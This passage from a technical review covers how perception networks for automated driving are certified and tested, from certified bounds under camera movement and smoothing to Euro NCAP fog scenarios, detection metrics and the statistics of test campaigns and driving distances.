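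The bounds still tend to be loose. Looseness is measured as the average distance between the upper and lower colour bounds, on a scale where 1.73 means that the bounds exclude nothing. For a toy bulldozer and a camera shift of 10 cm, the computed distance was 0.85, while randomly sampled camera positions spanned 0.31. The calculation took 45 minutes for an image of 80 by 80 pixels. For a simulated airport and a rotation of 0.06 degrees, the computed distance was 0.40 and the sampled one 0.02. The true value lies between the two figures in each case, since sampling can miss extremes. The study does not verify a network on the bounded images.

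Estornell and colleagues instead consider objects that move independently. They split the scene into objects, bound each one under its own movement and combine the results. They can also propagate the bounds through a simple controller. They test this on cartoon-like simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a two-link arm.

### Learned generators of conditions

For a perturbation with no known short formula, such as how a wet road looks at dusk, a developer can train a second network, a generator, to produce images of it from a few numbers. The generator's output feeds into the perception network, and the verifier treats the pair as one network whose inputs are those numbers.

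Two competition benchmarks work this way. In one, a generator slants handwritten digits before a classifier labels them. In the other, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The combined network in the aircraft benchmark has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, the verifier can cover a wide range of situations.

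It is hard to know what those two numbers cover because they have no fixed physical meaning. If the generator never learned to draw a puddle that reflects the sky, no setting will produce one. Estornell and colleagues warn that methods based on learned generators may therefore miss images that really occur. A proof over every setting would still be valid, but only for the images the generator can draw.

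*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, uses a generator more safely. The manufacturer had a formula for how the optics blur a distant fire, but verifiers could not handle it, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it. The network takes the fire's horizontal and vertical offset, its intensity and a blur parameter that depends on manufacturing, and outputs a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The researchers judged the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Engineers can measure this error against the formula and, if necessary, add it to the bounds. Checking that the formula itself matches the optics still requires measurements.

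### Smoothing over angles and distances

Randomized smoothing can also work on physical parameters. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds the noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. The program rotates the image by many random angles and takes a vote. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the winning class gets at least 90% of the vote, the formula for the radius would give 10·Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 12.8 degrees.

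That calculation assumes that rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 10 gives the same result as rotating it by 15. On a pixel grid it doesn't, because each rotation interpolates and rounds the pixel values again, so Fischer and colleagues also have to bound the interpolation error. They offer three guarantees: a heuristic one, one that holds over a distribution of images, and one for each individual image.

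Changes that combine exactly are easier to certify. Two shifts, for example, add up to a single shift, provided that the picture loses nothing at its edges. *TSS* (2020) fills the gap left by a shift with a reflection of the picture, because black borders would break the proof. A real camera that turns would instead see new scenery there. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes that do not combine exactly, such as pixelation and most kinds of blur, but its certified accuracy is lower for them than for rotation.

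Lidar data avoid the interpolation problem, since software can move each measured point exactly. *TPC* (2022) certifies networks that classify or segment point clouds under rotation and other deformations. *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) reports that for a rotation of 3 degrees, its certificate was three times as large as earlier work allowed and took a twentieth of the time. But rotating recorded points only approximates rotating the object. If a car turned in front of a real lidar, the laser would reach surfaces it had not measured before.

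### A certificate for camera and lidar together

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a driving task. It certifies detectors that combine a camera with lidar, using scenes from the CARLA simulator. One car stands in front of another, and the certificate covers either every orientation of the front car within 30 degrees of straight ahead or every distance from 10 to 15 metres. The detector must report the front car with at least 80% confidence or, in a separate test, place a three-dimensional box that overlaps the true box by at least half. Overlap is the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

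The method divides the range into small steps, 0.1 degrees for orientation, and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the data at each step. It uses the median of the results. The images between two steps differ slightly from the nearest one tested. Let M_x and M_p be the largest such differences for the camera and the lidar, and σ_x and σ_p the corresponding noise levels. The median between steps is then at least as high as the lowest value, over all steps, of a smaller percentile:

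q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

If M_x/σ_x is 0.4 and M_p/σ_p is 0.3, the root is 0.5 and q is about 0.31. The program then looks up the 31st percentile of the detector's confidence at each step. If the lowest of these is above 80%, the program certifies the car as detected throughout the range.

The table gives the percentage of 62 simulated scenes that Huang and colleagues certified for the full range.

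| Detector | Sensors | Orientation: detected | Orientation: box | Distance: detected | Distance: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 99.7 | 0 | 85.5 | 0 |

According to the paper's summary, it certifies detection in all scenes and accurate boxes in 53% for changes of orientation. The two figures come from different detectors, and a car would normally rely on one. Combining sensors helps in some cases, but FocalsConv, which combines them, got no certificates for changes of distance, while the camera-only detector got 27.4%.

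Many of the zeros reflect limits of the certification method rather than failures of the detectors. When Huang and colleagues searched the distance range in small steps for failures of the smoothed MVX-Net, its box passed in every scene, yet they could certify none of the scenes. The certified share of 99.7% for orientation must be an error, because the same kind of search found failures of the smoothed MVX-Net in 6.5% of scenes, and no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.7%.

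The certificates hold with 95% confidence, on the further assumption that within a small enough step, the change in the data is never larger than at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it. But their method needs no formula for the images, so it can use whatever the simulator draws, including parallax and hidden surfaces. The camera images are only 64 by 87 pixels.

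### The proof is about the image model

Each of these certificates covers only images that a formula, scene model, generator or simulator can produce. If a real camera produces an image outside that set, the certificate doesn't apply to it, even if the verifier is sound.

Even small modelling choices affect the result. When a camera turns, part of the new view was outside the original photograph, so the program has to fill that part with made-up pixels, which don't show what the camera would have seen. Durand and colleagues tried five ways to fill the gap in CIFAR-10 images. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the certified share was 33% with a grey border and 42% with reflected or repeated edges.

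Simple models of natural perturbations also omit larger effects. A homography cannot represent a lamp post coming between the camera and the sign. Fog scatters light and hides distant objects more than near ones, but a simple haze formula fades the whole picture equally. A single brightness parameter cannot describe the shadow of a passing lorry, which darkens part of the sign and moves across it.

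Even when each perturbation has a good model, a certificate for 5 degrees of yaw and another for a darker image do not cover a camera that turns at dusk. The developer has to verify both changes together. If each parameter's range must be split into 200 pieces, two parameters need 40,000 pieces and three need 8 million.

A proof that relies on a learned generator also needs empirical evidence. Someone must compare the generator's images with real photographs and show that its range includes the conditions the vehicle will meet. Those photographs are only a sample, so this comparison has the same kind of uncertainty as testing, and a proof over the generator's settings cannot remove it.

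A good reply to this criticism is that a set written as "yaw from 0 to 5 degrees, flat sign, black border" can be inspected. An engineer can compare it with the operational design domain, notice that it leaves out rain or a bent sign, and ask for a wider set. Omissions are much harder to spot in a large collection of photographs.

The developer can also allow for errors in the model, for example by photographing a sign at known angles, comparing the pictures with the model's predictions, and widening the bounds on every pixel by the largest difference. That difference may still be smaller than the model's worst error, but the allowance is explicit. The wider bounds also make the proof harder. If the difference were eight grey levels, the proof would have to cover a norm ball of radius 8/255 in addition to the camera movement, and that radius is hard to certify even without any movement.

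## How is a scenario-based test of perception built and scored?

A scenario-based test can use real fog without a mathematical description of it, but engineers still have to decide how thick the fog should be, who crosses the road in it and what counts as a failure. They usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), turn it into scenarios and choose values for everything that varies. They then obtain sensor data, establish the right answer, score the network's output and compare the score with a limit. A pedestrian crossing in front of a car in fog is a good example because fog makes almost every step harder.

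### From operating conditions to concrete cases

Standards bodies have covered part of this work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites ISO 34503, a taxonomy for describing an ODD, and ISO 34505, a 2025 standard on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases. But Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, describe the step from a taxonomy to a set of tests as unstructured, and completeness as theoretical. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so the realistic aim is to cover the essential ones.

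Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, divided this step into three levels, which later work still uses:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "an adult walks into the road from the near side, in fog, as a car approaches".
- A logical scenario names the parameters, such as the car's speed and the visibility, and gives each a range.
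- A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so that a laboratory can run it and repeat it.

Scenarios are described at different levels because the experts who look for hazards use ordinary language, while a simulator or test track needs numerical values. A scenario becomes a test case once it has pass/fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

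The table presents the example as a logical scenario. The car speeds, impact points and light conditions come from *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the current protocol of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. The faster walking speed comes from its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reports trials with dark and high-visibility clothing. The visibility values are only illustrative.

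| Parameter | Range | Values to test | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 10 to 60 km/h | every 10 km/h | 6 |
| Point on the car's front that would strike the pedestrian without braking | 10% to 90% of the car's width | 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% | 5 |
| Light | day or night | both | 2 |
| Visibility | 50 to 800 m | 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 m | 5 |
| Walking speed | 5 to 8 km/h | 5 and 8 km/h | 2 |
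| Clothing | ordinary, dark or high-visibility | all | 3 |

The first three rows give 60 combinations, and all six give 1,800 concrete cases. Testing the car's speed every 5 km/h instead of every 10 would raise the total to 3,300.

Visibility is a better parameter than "light" or "dense" fog because engineers can measure it. By the usual convention, it is the distance at which about 5% of an object's contrast remains. In even fog, the share that remains at a distance d is roughly

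exp(−3·d / V),

where V is the visibility. A car at 60 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop on dry asphalt, by the stopping-distance formula used for the stop sign. At that distance, a pedestrian keeps 58% of their contrast if the visibility is 200 metres, but only 12% if it is 50 metres.

On wet asphalt, the same car needs 74 metres to stop. If visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian has about 1% of their contrast left at the point where braking must begin, so a camera has little chance of detecting them in time. The sensible requirement is that the car should already have slowed down, or that the ODD should exclude this case.

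Even a list of values does not fully specify a scenario. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) distinguishes concrete scenarios described by attributes from those described by trajectories. A walking speed of 5 km/h is an attribute, and a pedestrian can follow many different paths and move in many different ways at that speed.

### Where the sensor data come from

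Recorded drives contain real fog and sensor noise, and developers can rerun every new version of a network on the same recording. But the recording fixes the type and position of the sensors, as Hoss and colleagues note. It also fixes the path of the car and details of the scene, such as the color of a pedestrian's coat. Most of the 1,800 combinations will probably never appear in a collection of ordinary drives.

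A test track gives much more control. Euro NCAP requires the pedestrian dummy's speed to stay within 0.2 km/h of its target, and the equipment must measure the car's position to within 3 cm. But its track tests require dry conditions and a horizontal visibility of more than one kilometre, which excludes every visibility in the table. They also exclude driving directly towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. Other tracks can produce artificial rain or fog, but Hoss and colleagues warn that these may not be realistic.

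For fog, Euro NCAP instead relies on the manufacturer's data from public roads. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), it asks how the manufacturer validated the function, on what dataset, and what evidence shows that the function classified objects correctly. Some loss of performance is acceptable as long as the function remains available. Fog is one of several "robustness layers", which are variations added to a standard scenario. Together, the layers for this crossing are worth 0.125 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, so a carmaker can gain little in the rating by performing well in fog.

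Simulators can produce all 1,800 cases and supply the pedestrian's exact position, but their weak point is the sensor model. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* explains that rain, fog and snow can create lidar returns that come from no real object. A simulator that leaves these out will overstate how well lidar works in fog. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the EU project ROADVIEW built detailed digital copies of some test sites, recorded harsh weather with cameras, lidar and radar, and validated models of sensor noise. Validating a simulator for this purpose takes more than checking that its images look realistic. Hoss and colleagues cite the argument that simulated data should make the driving function behave as it does with real data.

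A cheaper method is to take a recording made in clear weather and add fog with software. The labels remain correct because the scene has not changed. But the software needs the distance to each object, which simple haze formulas ignore, and a simple filter leaves out the glow of the car's own headlights in fog at night. The driver in the recording also behaved as people do in clear weather.

Generative world models are networks that learn from driving videos and produce new ones from a description or a sequence of driving actions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) explains that the ODD can be used to filter generated scenarios, keeping those relevant to the system's intended use. A convincing video may still show the wrong visibility or place a pedestrian somewhere other than where the description specified. Someone therefore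 has to measure the fog and label the pedestrian in the generated video, much as in a real recording.

### Who decides where the pedestrian was?

Outside a simulator, engineers need a reference, an estimate of the scene that is more accurate than the one under test. People usually make it by labelling the recorded images, helped by software that uses both earlier and later images. In dense fog, or when signs are far away at night, they may miss the same things the network misses, and those misses will not count as errors.

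Satellite positioning with a correction signal can locate a person to within a few centimetres, although buildings and trees interfere with the signal. The person has to carry the equipment in a backpack, which changes how they appear to the sensors. Drones avoid this problem and can film people behind parked cars, but fog obstructs their view as well.

Hoss and colleagues also describe a proposal to use the majority result from the car's sensors as the reference. If most sensors detect a pedestrian and one does not, the reference includes the pedestrian. This could work without human labour over very large driving distances, but as of 2021 nobody appeared to have applied it to real vehicle data. Fog is a difficult case because it can degrade several sensors at once, and the majority may then be wrong.

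### Corruption suites

A corruption suite applies a fixed list of software changes to existing data, usually at several levels of severity. ImageNet-C, the set of altered photographs, has 15 main types of corruption at five levels each. For driving, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite by Dong and colleagues with 27 types of corruption for three-dimensional object detection. The suite covers weather, sensor noise, distortion from movement, deformed objects and misaligned sensors. Misalignment matters for cars that combine a camera with lidar, because their data can give different positions for the same pedestrian even when each sensor works perfectly.

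Researchers often average the scores over all types and levels. The average gives a rare corruption the same weight as a common one, and it can hide a complete failure in fog behind good results on noise. Reporting the worst score reveals such a failure, but that score depends heavily on how severe the top level is. Readers would therefore need to know how thick the fog was in each case to compare the very low worst scores of the 61 detectors described earlier with the good result of Lazar and colleagues in recorded fog.

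*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a different score: the average intensity at which a detector first fails. For each image, the study raises the intensity of a corruption step by step and records the lowest intensity at which the detector fails. If a detector first fails at 0.2 on one image and at 0.6 on another, its score is 0.4. The study tests four detectors, including a 2020 version of YOLO and a more recent one, under seven effects: fog, rain, snow, darkness, brightness, flare and shadow.

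Unlike a pass rate at one level, this score shows how much margin a detector has. It is less informative if the detector fails at one intensity and recovers at the next, or fails between two steps. It is also measured in intensity, so a score of 0.4 can't be compared with an ODD limit of 200 metres' visibility until someone converts one into the other, for instance with the contrast formula above.

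### The German traffic-sign method

Researchers from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) helped develop a complete procedure of this kind. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) applied it to two networks that sort German traffic signs into 43 classes. One, pretrained on ImageNet, classified 99.0% of the 12,630 test images correctly. A smaller one trained only on traffic signs reached 97.4%.

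The testers first list robustness properties, each a type of image change with limits, such as rotation by up to a given angle. They take the images that the network classifies correctly and search for a change within those limits that makes it fail. The robustness score is the share of these images for which they find no such change. The search can miss a change that causes failure, so the true share may be lower than the score but not higher.

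Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation, brightness and hue. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, the search found changes that caused errors in about half the images on the smaller network and almost all on the more accurate one. The developers had trained both networks on rotated and recoloured signs, which explains at least part of this pattern.

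The testers then made the properties more realistic. Both networks were much less robust when some parts of the picture could brighten while others darkened than when the whole picture changed equally. Robustness to a single sticker on the sign was very low.

Combining changes also lowered the scores. One network scored 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it, and 85.5% for both together. The network failed on at most 12.3% of the images (5.3% plus 7.0%) when the changes were made separately, but on 14.5% when they were combined. At least 2.2% of the images therefore failed only under the combination, and separate tests could not have revealed those failures.

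Finally, the testers group the failures to find common causes, such as direct sunlight or very low brightness, and use those causes to improve the training data and write new properties. Berghoff and colleagues trained the networks with few resources and expect commercial networks to do better. The method does not depend on the network. BSI later worked with the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT on *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues).

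### Which misses matter?

Scoring a detector is more complicated than scoring a classifier, because the tester must first match each reported object to a real one. Under common rules, the two match if their bounding boxes overlap by at least half, or if their centres are within two metres. Under the two-metre rule, a pedestrian in the lane can match a detection that places them on the pavement.

After matching, the tester can calculate precision, the share of reported pedestrians that are real, and recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision, the standard score for detectors, summarises precision over the whole range of recall.

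Recall doesn't depend on whether missed detections are isolated or consecutive, and average precision may not either, but consecutive misses can be more dangerous. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames at ten frames per second, with one pedestrian in each, and the network misses 30, giving a recall of 97%. If the missed frames are isolated, software that tracks objects over time can probably fill the gaps. If they are consecutive, the network fails to detect the pedestrian for three seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time, although it could have stopped in 27 metres on dry asphalt.

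Better measures take account of several things:

- **Distance and position.** One simple method, which Hoss and colleagues describe, assigns a weight to each part of the field of view. A miss directly in front of the car counts for more than one far away or off to the side.
- **Duration.** Tracking scores record whether the system followed an object for more than 80% of its time in view or less than 20%. For braking, the longest gap inside the stopping distance is more useful, because a pedestrian tracked for 90% of the time may be lost during the last second.
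- **Object type.** "Incurred severity" compares the worst harm that could follow from the network's output with the worst harm that could follow from the correct output. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist has a positive value if the car drives less cautiously around cyclists, and a value of zero if it treats them alike.

Other measures involve the planner. The tester runs it on the network's list of objects and then on the reference list, and compares the results. One version compares the sets of safe actions. If the reference contains a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the safe set may contain only braking. If the network has missed the pedestrian, the set based on its list will also contain driving on, and the test marks the error as dangerous. The test does not flag a missed pedestrian who is walking away on the far pavement.

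Another version, the planning KL divergence, uses a planner trained to imitate human drivers. It measures how much perception errors change the probability the planner assigns to the path the human driver actually took. Hoss and colleagues report that this metric would have significantly changed the ranking in a public detection contest, and that it agreed better with people's judgement of which errors are dangerous. But the score depends on the planner. An error that is harmless with one version may be serious with the next, so the developer may have to repeat the scoring after each update.

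### Setting the limit

A pass/fail rule for the example at 50 km/h could require the network to report the pedestrian before the car is 31 metres away, and never to lose them for more than 0.3 seconds after that. The limit is 31 metres rather than 27 because the car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. It should be longer on a damp road.

Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole system's safety may be unclear. They want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together and record their reasons. In this example, the reasons would include the assumed friction and reaction time.

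A test can instead judge the vehicle's behaviour. Schäfer and Cichon place cubes of different sizes in its path and record whether it crashes or stops safely. Euro NCAP measures the speed of impact. In a test at 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30 and red anything faster. Within the standard range of each scenario, green earns full marks and yellow three quarters.

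The manufacturer predicts the colour of each of the 60 cells, and Euro NCAP checks up to ten at random, five by day and five by night. The random choice makes it harder to tune a car to a few known tests. If the manufacturer does not support its predictions with simulations and the laboratory runs three tests in the standard range, the car keeps 67% of the score when two predictions are correct and nothing when only one is.

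A vehicle test includes the effects that matter most to the public, but it can miss weak perception. If the network detects a pedestrian late and strong brakes prevent the crash, the vehicle still passes. Developers therefore need results for both the vehicle and its perception system.

### Choosing which cases to run

The single crossing has 1,800 cases, too many to run on a track. Experts can shorten the list by grouping values that should have the same effect, then testing one value from each group plus the values at the boundaries. This works well for ordinary software but is riskier for neural networks. A slight change in the weather can sometimes alter a network's output drastically, so one value may not represent its group.

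Experts also supply the conditions, often from checklists or from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate. Software can generate every combination of these conditions that the ontology allows, including ones that no expert would have thought of, but it cannot add a condition that nobody has entered.

Accident and field data show which situations are common and which cause harm. Euro NCAP used crash statistics and detailed accident databases to select its scenarios. It also required that each test challenge current systems and that laboratories be able to repeat it. Requiring repeatability is reasonable, but it makes fog difficult to include because fog is hard to reproduce. Accident data also mainly reflect the mistakes of human drivers, and a network may fail in situations where people do not.

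Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases systematically. Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values from different parameters to appear together in at least one test. Thirty well-chosen cases achieve this for the table above. They include night with a visibility of 50 metres, night with dark clothing, and dark clothing with a visibility of 50 metres. But no case has to combine all three conditions, even though that combination is probably the most dangerous.

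The common coverage measures leave out different things:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ODD coverage | listed conditions with at least one test | conditions missing from the list, and most combinations |
| Grid coverage | chosen cells that have a result | values between the cells |
| Pairwise coverage | pairs of parameter values | failures that need three or more conditions together |
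| Exposure coverage | share of recorded driving that resembles a tested scenario | rare events |
| Distance driven | kilometres | what happened during them |

A high coverage figure can therefore mean little. In 2026, Euro NCAP's scenario of a car braking behind another car grew from four cases to 77 combinations of speed and impact point. Under the old grid, testing just those four cases could have been reported as full coverage.

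Search methods are designed to find failures rather than cover the range. In the fog example, the program could run 50 random cases in a simulator and calculate a margin for each: the distance at which the network first detects the pedestrian minus the stopping distance. It would then keep trying new cases close to those with the smallest margins until the margin fell below zero or time ran out. Li and colleagues describe more elaborate versions, in which reinforcement learning trains the surrounding vehicles to provoke a crash. One such method sped up testing by several orders of magnitude.

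The failures a search finds help engineers repair the system, but their number doesn't show how often the car would fail in traffic, because the program deliberately seeks out failures. Some may also be faults of the simulator, so engineers should reproduce the important ones with real sensors. If a search finds no failures, that result applies only to the parameters it was allowed to vary. In Euro NCAP's research, Palao and colleagues found that a few traffic cones beside the car's path, or a parked car, could greatly reduce the braking response of some vehicles that had scored well without them. The six parameters in the table don't include cones, so a search over them would have missed the cones' effect.

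## What does a passed test campaign prove?

If a system passes every test in a campaign, and the tests are a fair sample of the conditions it will meet, the result puts an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose that each test has the same unknown probability p of failing and that no test affects another. The probability of passing all n tests is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.049. A system that failed 1% of the time or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, very nearly,

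p < 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% confidence means that the method would wrongly clear a system at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this system has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely that was before the test results were known.

Stricter claims need proportionally more tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent tests without a miss. One miss in n tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two misses raise it to 6.3/n.

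### How far would a car have to drive?

Human drivers on German motorways had about one fatal accident per 662 million km. If each kilometre counts as a test, an automated car would have to drive three times that distance, about 2 billion km, without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its fatal accident rate is no higher.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for all American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. It required 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in 12.5 years. Reported crashes of any kind are far more common, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough, and the same fleet would cover that in about a month.

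A rule that allows no accidents fails most good cars. A car as safe as human drivers would average three fatal accidents in 2 billion km, so it would pass only 5% of the time. Even a car twice as safe would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing some accidents gives a good car a better chance of passing, but the test distance has to increase to keep bad cars from passing too. The table shows this for the motorway figure at 95% confidence.

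| Fatal accidents allowed | Distance, billion km | Times safer than human drivers to pass half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 1.4 |

This explains the 6.62 billion km that *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) quotes as the distance needed to demonstrate a reduction in fatal accidents on such a road. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt calculated the figure by multiplying 662 million km by ten. They assumed that the car is about twice as safe as human drivers, that it should have an even chance of passing, and that up to five fatal accidents are acceptable in the test. The exact factor for five accidents is 10.5, which gives the 7.0 in the table. A much safer car could demonstrate a reduction in less than a third of the distance, so the figure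 is not a minimum for every vehicle.

Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, treats accidents as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at a constant average rate. Wachenfeld concludes that nobody can afford to prove automated cars' safety statistically through real driving before the cars are in mass use, and proposes restricting their use at first and adjusting the restriction as data come in.

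Small improvements are much harder to show than large ones. According to Kalra and Paddock, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers needs 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet that is 5% safer needs 215 billion miles for an 80% chance. They assume the human death rate stays fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

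*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car twice as safe as human drivers, RAND's formula gives only a little over half the distance that an exact calculation requires. The objection matters less for a car 20% safer, because about 43 deaths would be expected over 5 billion miles.

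### Failures that fall between the tests

A network can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in a narrow range of conditions. Suppose fog severity runs from 0 to 1 and the network fails only between 0.40 and 0.41, which is 1% of the range. If a tester picks 100 severities at random, the probability that none falls in this range is 0.99 to the power 100, or 0.37. The tester would need about 300 picks to bring this probability below 5%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule.

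Evenly spaced tests do better here. If the tester divides the range into hundredths and tests the middle of each, the 100 tests cannot miss a failing interval that is one hundredth of the range wide. But the tester has to know the width in advance, and the number of tests needed grows quickly with more parameters. If the network fails only when each of six parameters is within a particular fifth of its range, the failing region is 0.0064% of all combinations. An even grid needs 15,625 tests to be certain of hitting that region, and random testing needs about 47,000 for a 95% chance.

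A system can pass a test in the most extreme condition and still fail in milder ones. Ghalan and colleagues blended clear and degraded images from a simulator to vary the strength of fog and low sun, and calculated the average steering error of a small steering network along a route. At full strength, the error was 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun. At a strength of 0.41, the fog error reached 101%, and at 0.60 the low-sun error reached 187%. The network would therefore have passed a test at full strength alone in both conditions. The fog error only just exceeded the tolerance, so the network may well fail only in a narrow range of fog strengths.

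One per cent of a severity range may account for more or less than one per cent of driving. A network that fails in the most common kind of fog will fail more often on the road than in tests spread evenly over the range, and one that fails in a very rare kind will fail less often.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent tests, and the frames of one drive are not independent. A network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. A car may enter difficult conditions and stay in them, the conditions may become steadily harder, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state.

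Salako and Zhao's model adds one number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and three hundred passes support a limit of only about 9%, not 1%. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes still conservative, and that a campaign with a few failures can give more confidence than one with none. This can happen because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster, while a perfect record may only mean that the tests have not yet reached a cluster.

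The tests must also contain the same mix of conditions as the road. Suppose that fog makes up 1% of the tests but 10% of the driving, and that the network fails one time in five in fog and never otherwise. Its failure rate is then 0.2% in the tests and 2% on the road. It has a 55% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, after which the developer would claim a rate below 1%, half the actual rate on the road. If no condition is more than ten times as common on the road as in the tests, the limit for the road is at most ten times the calculated one. If a condition never occurs in the tests, as with fog on Euro NCAP's test track, the tests put no limit on the failure rate in that condition.

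Wrong reference labels can hide failures. If they conceal half of the network's errors at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. In dense fog, where labellers and networks tend to make the same mistakes, the recorded failures could be a small share of the real ones, and nobody can work out the correction without a better reference.

Finally, the software must stay the same. After retraining, earlier tests no longer count unless the developer can argue that their results carry over. Recorded data is easy to rerun, but a developer who repairs the failures found in 300 tests has fitted the network to those tests, so a perfect score on the same 300 shows only that the repairs worked on those cases. The developer needs new tests to put a limit on the failure rate.

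### Testing more where failures are likely

Importance sampling deliberately uses the wrong mix of conditions and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the probability of a condition x in real use, q(x) its probability in the tests, and f(x) equal to 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · sum of f(x)·p(x)/q(x) over all n tests.

For example, suppose that fog occurs in 1% of drives but a developer runs 1,000 tests with half of them in fog. The network fails 50 times in fog and once in clear weather. Each fog failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the clear-weather failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimate is

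(50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.00298,

or about 0.3%, although 5.1% of the tests failed. With the natural mix, the developer would need about 50,000 tests to see 50 failures in fog.

The example also shows the weakness of the method. The total depends heavily on whether the one clear-weather failure happened to occur, because it counts for more than all 50 failures in fog. Without it, the estimate would be 0.1%. But 500 passes in clear weather would show only that the failure rate there is below 0.6%, so the overall rate could still be several times the estimate. Running more tests in fog makes the failure rate in fog more certain but leaves fewer tests for other conditions. The developer must also know how common fog is, since doubling p(x) for fog doubles the contribution of every failure in it.

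### Search first, then reweight

Developers often do not know in advance which conditions cause failures. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combined a search for failures with an estimate of the probability of failure. They tested a neural network that finds the corners of a runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator generated each image from two numbers, the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The network failed a test if it did not detect the runway.

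After each round, the program fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the chance of failure at every angle and distance, along with its own uncertainty. The program then chooses three new tests:

- one where the model is most uncertain, to explore;
- one near the predicted border between success and failure, to locate the border more exactly;
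- one inside a predicted failure region, drawn according to how often such approaches occur.

The first two choices also favour common approaches at the start, but this preference fades over the rounds.

The search found 571 failures in 999 runs. To estimate the failure rate for ordinary landings, Moss and colleagues used the model to predict failure or success at each of 250,000 grid points over the two parameters, then weighted the points by how likely they are in operation. The estimated rate was 0.0058, or about one missed detection in 170. At that rate, plain sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs.

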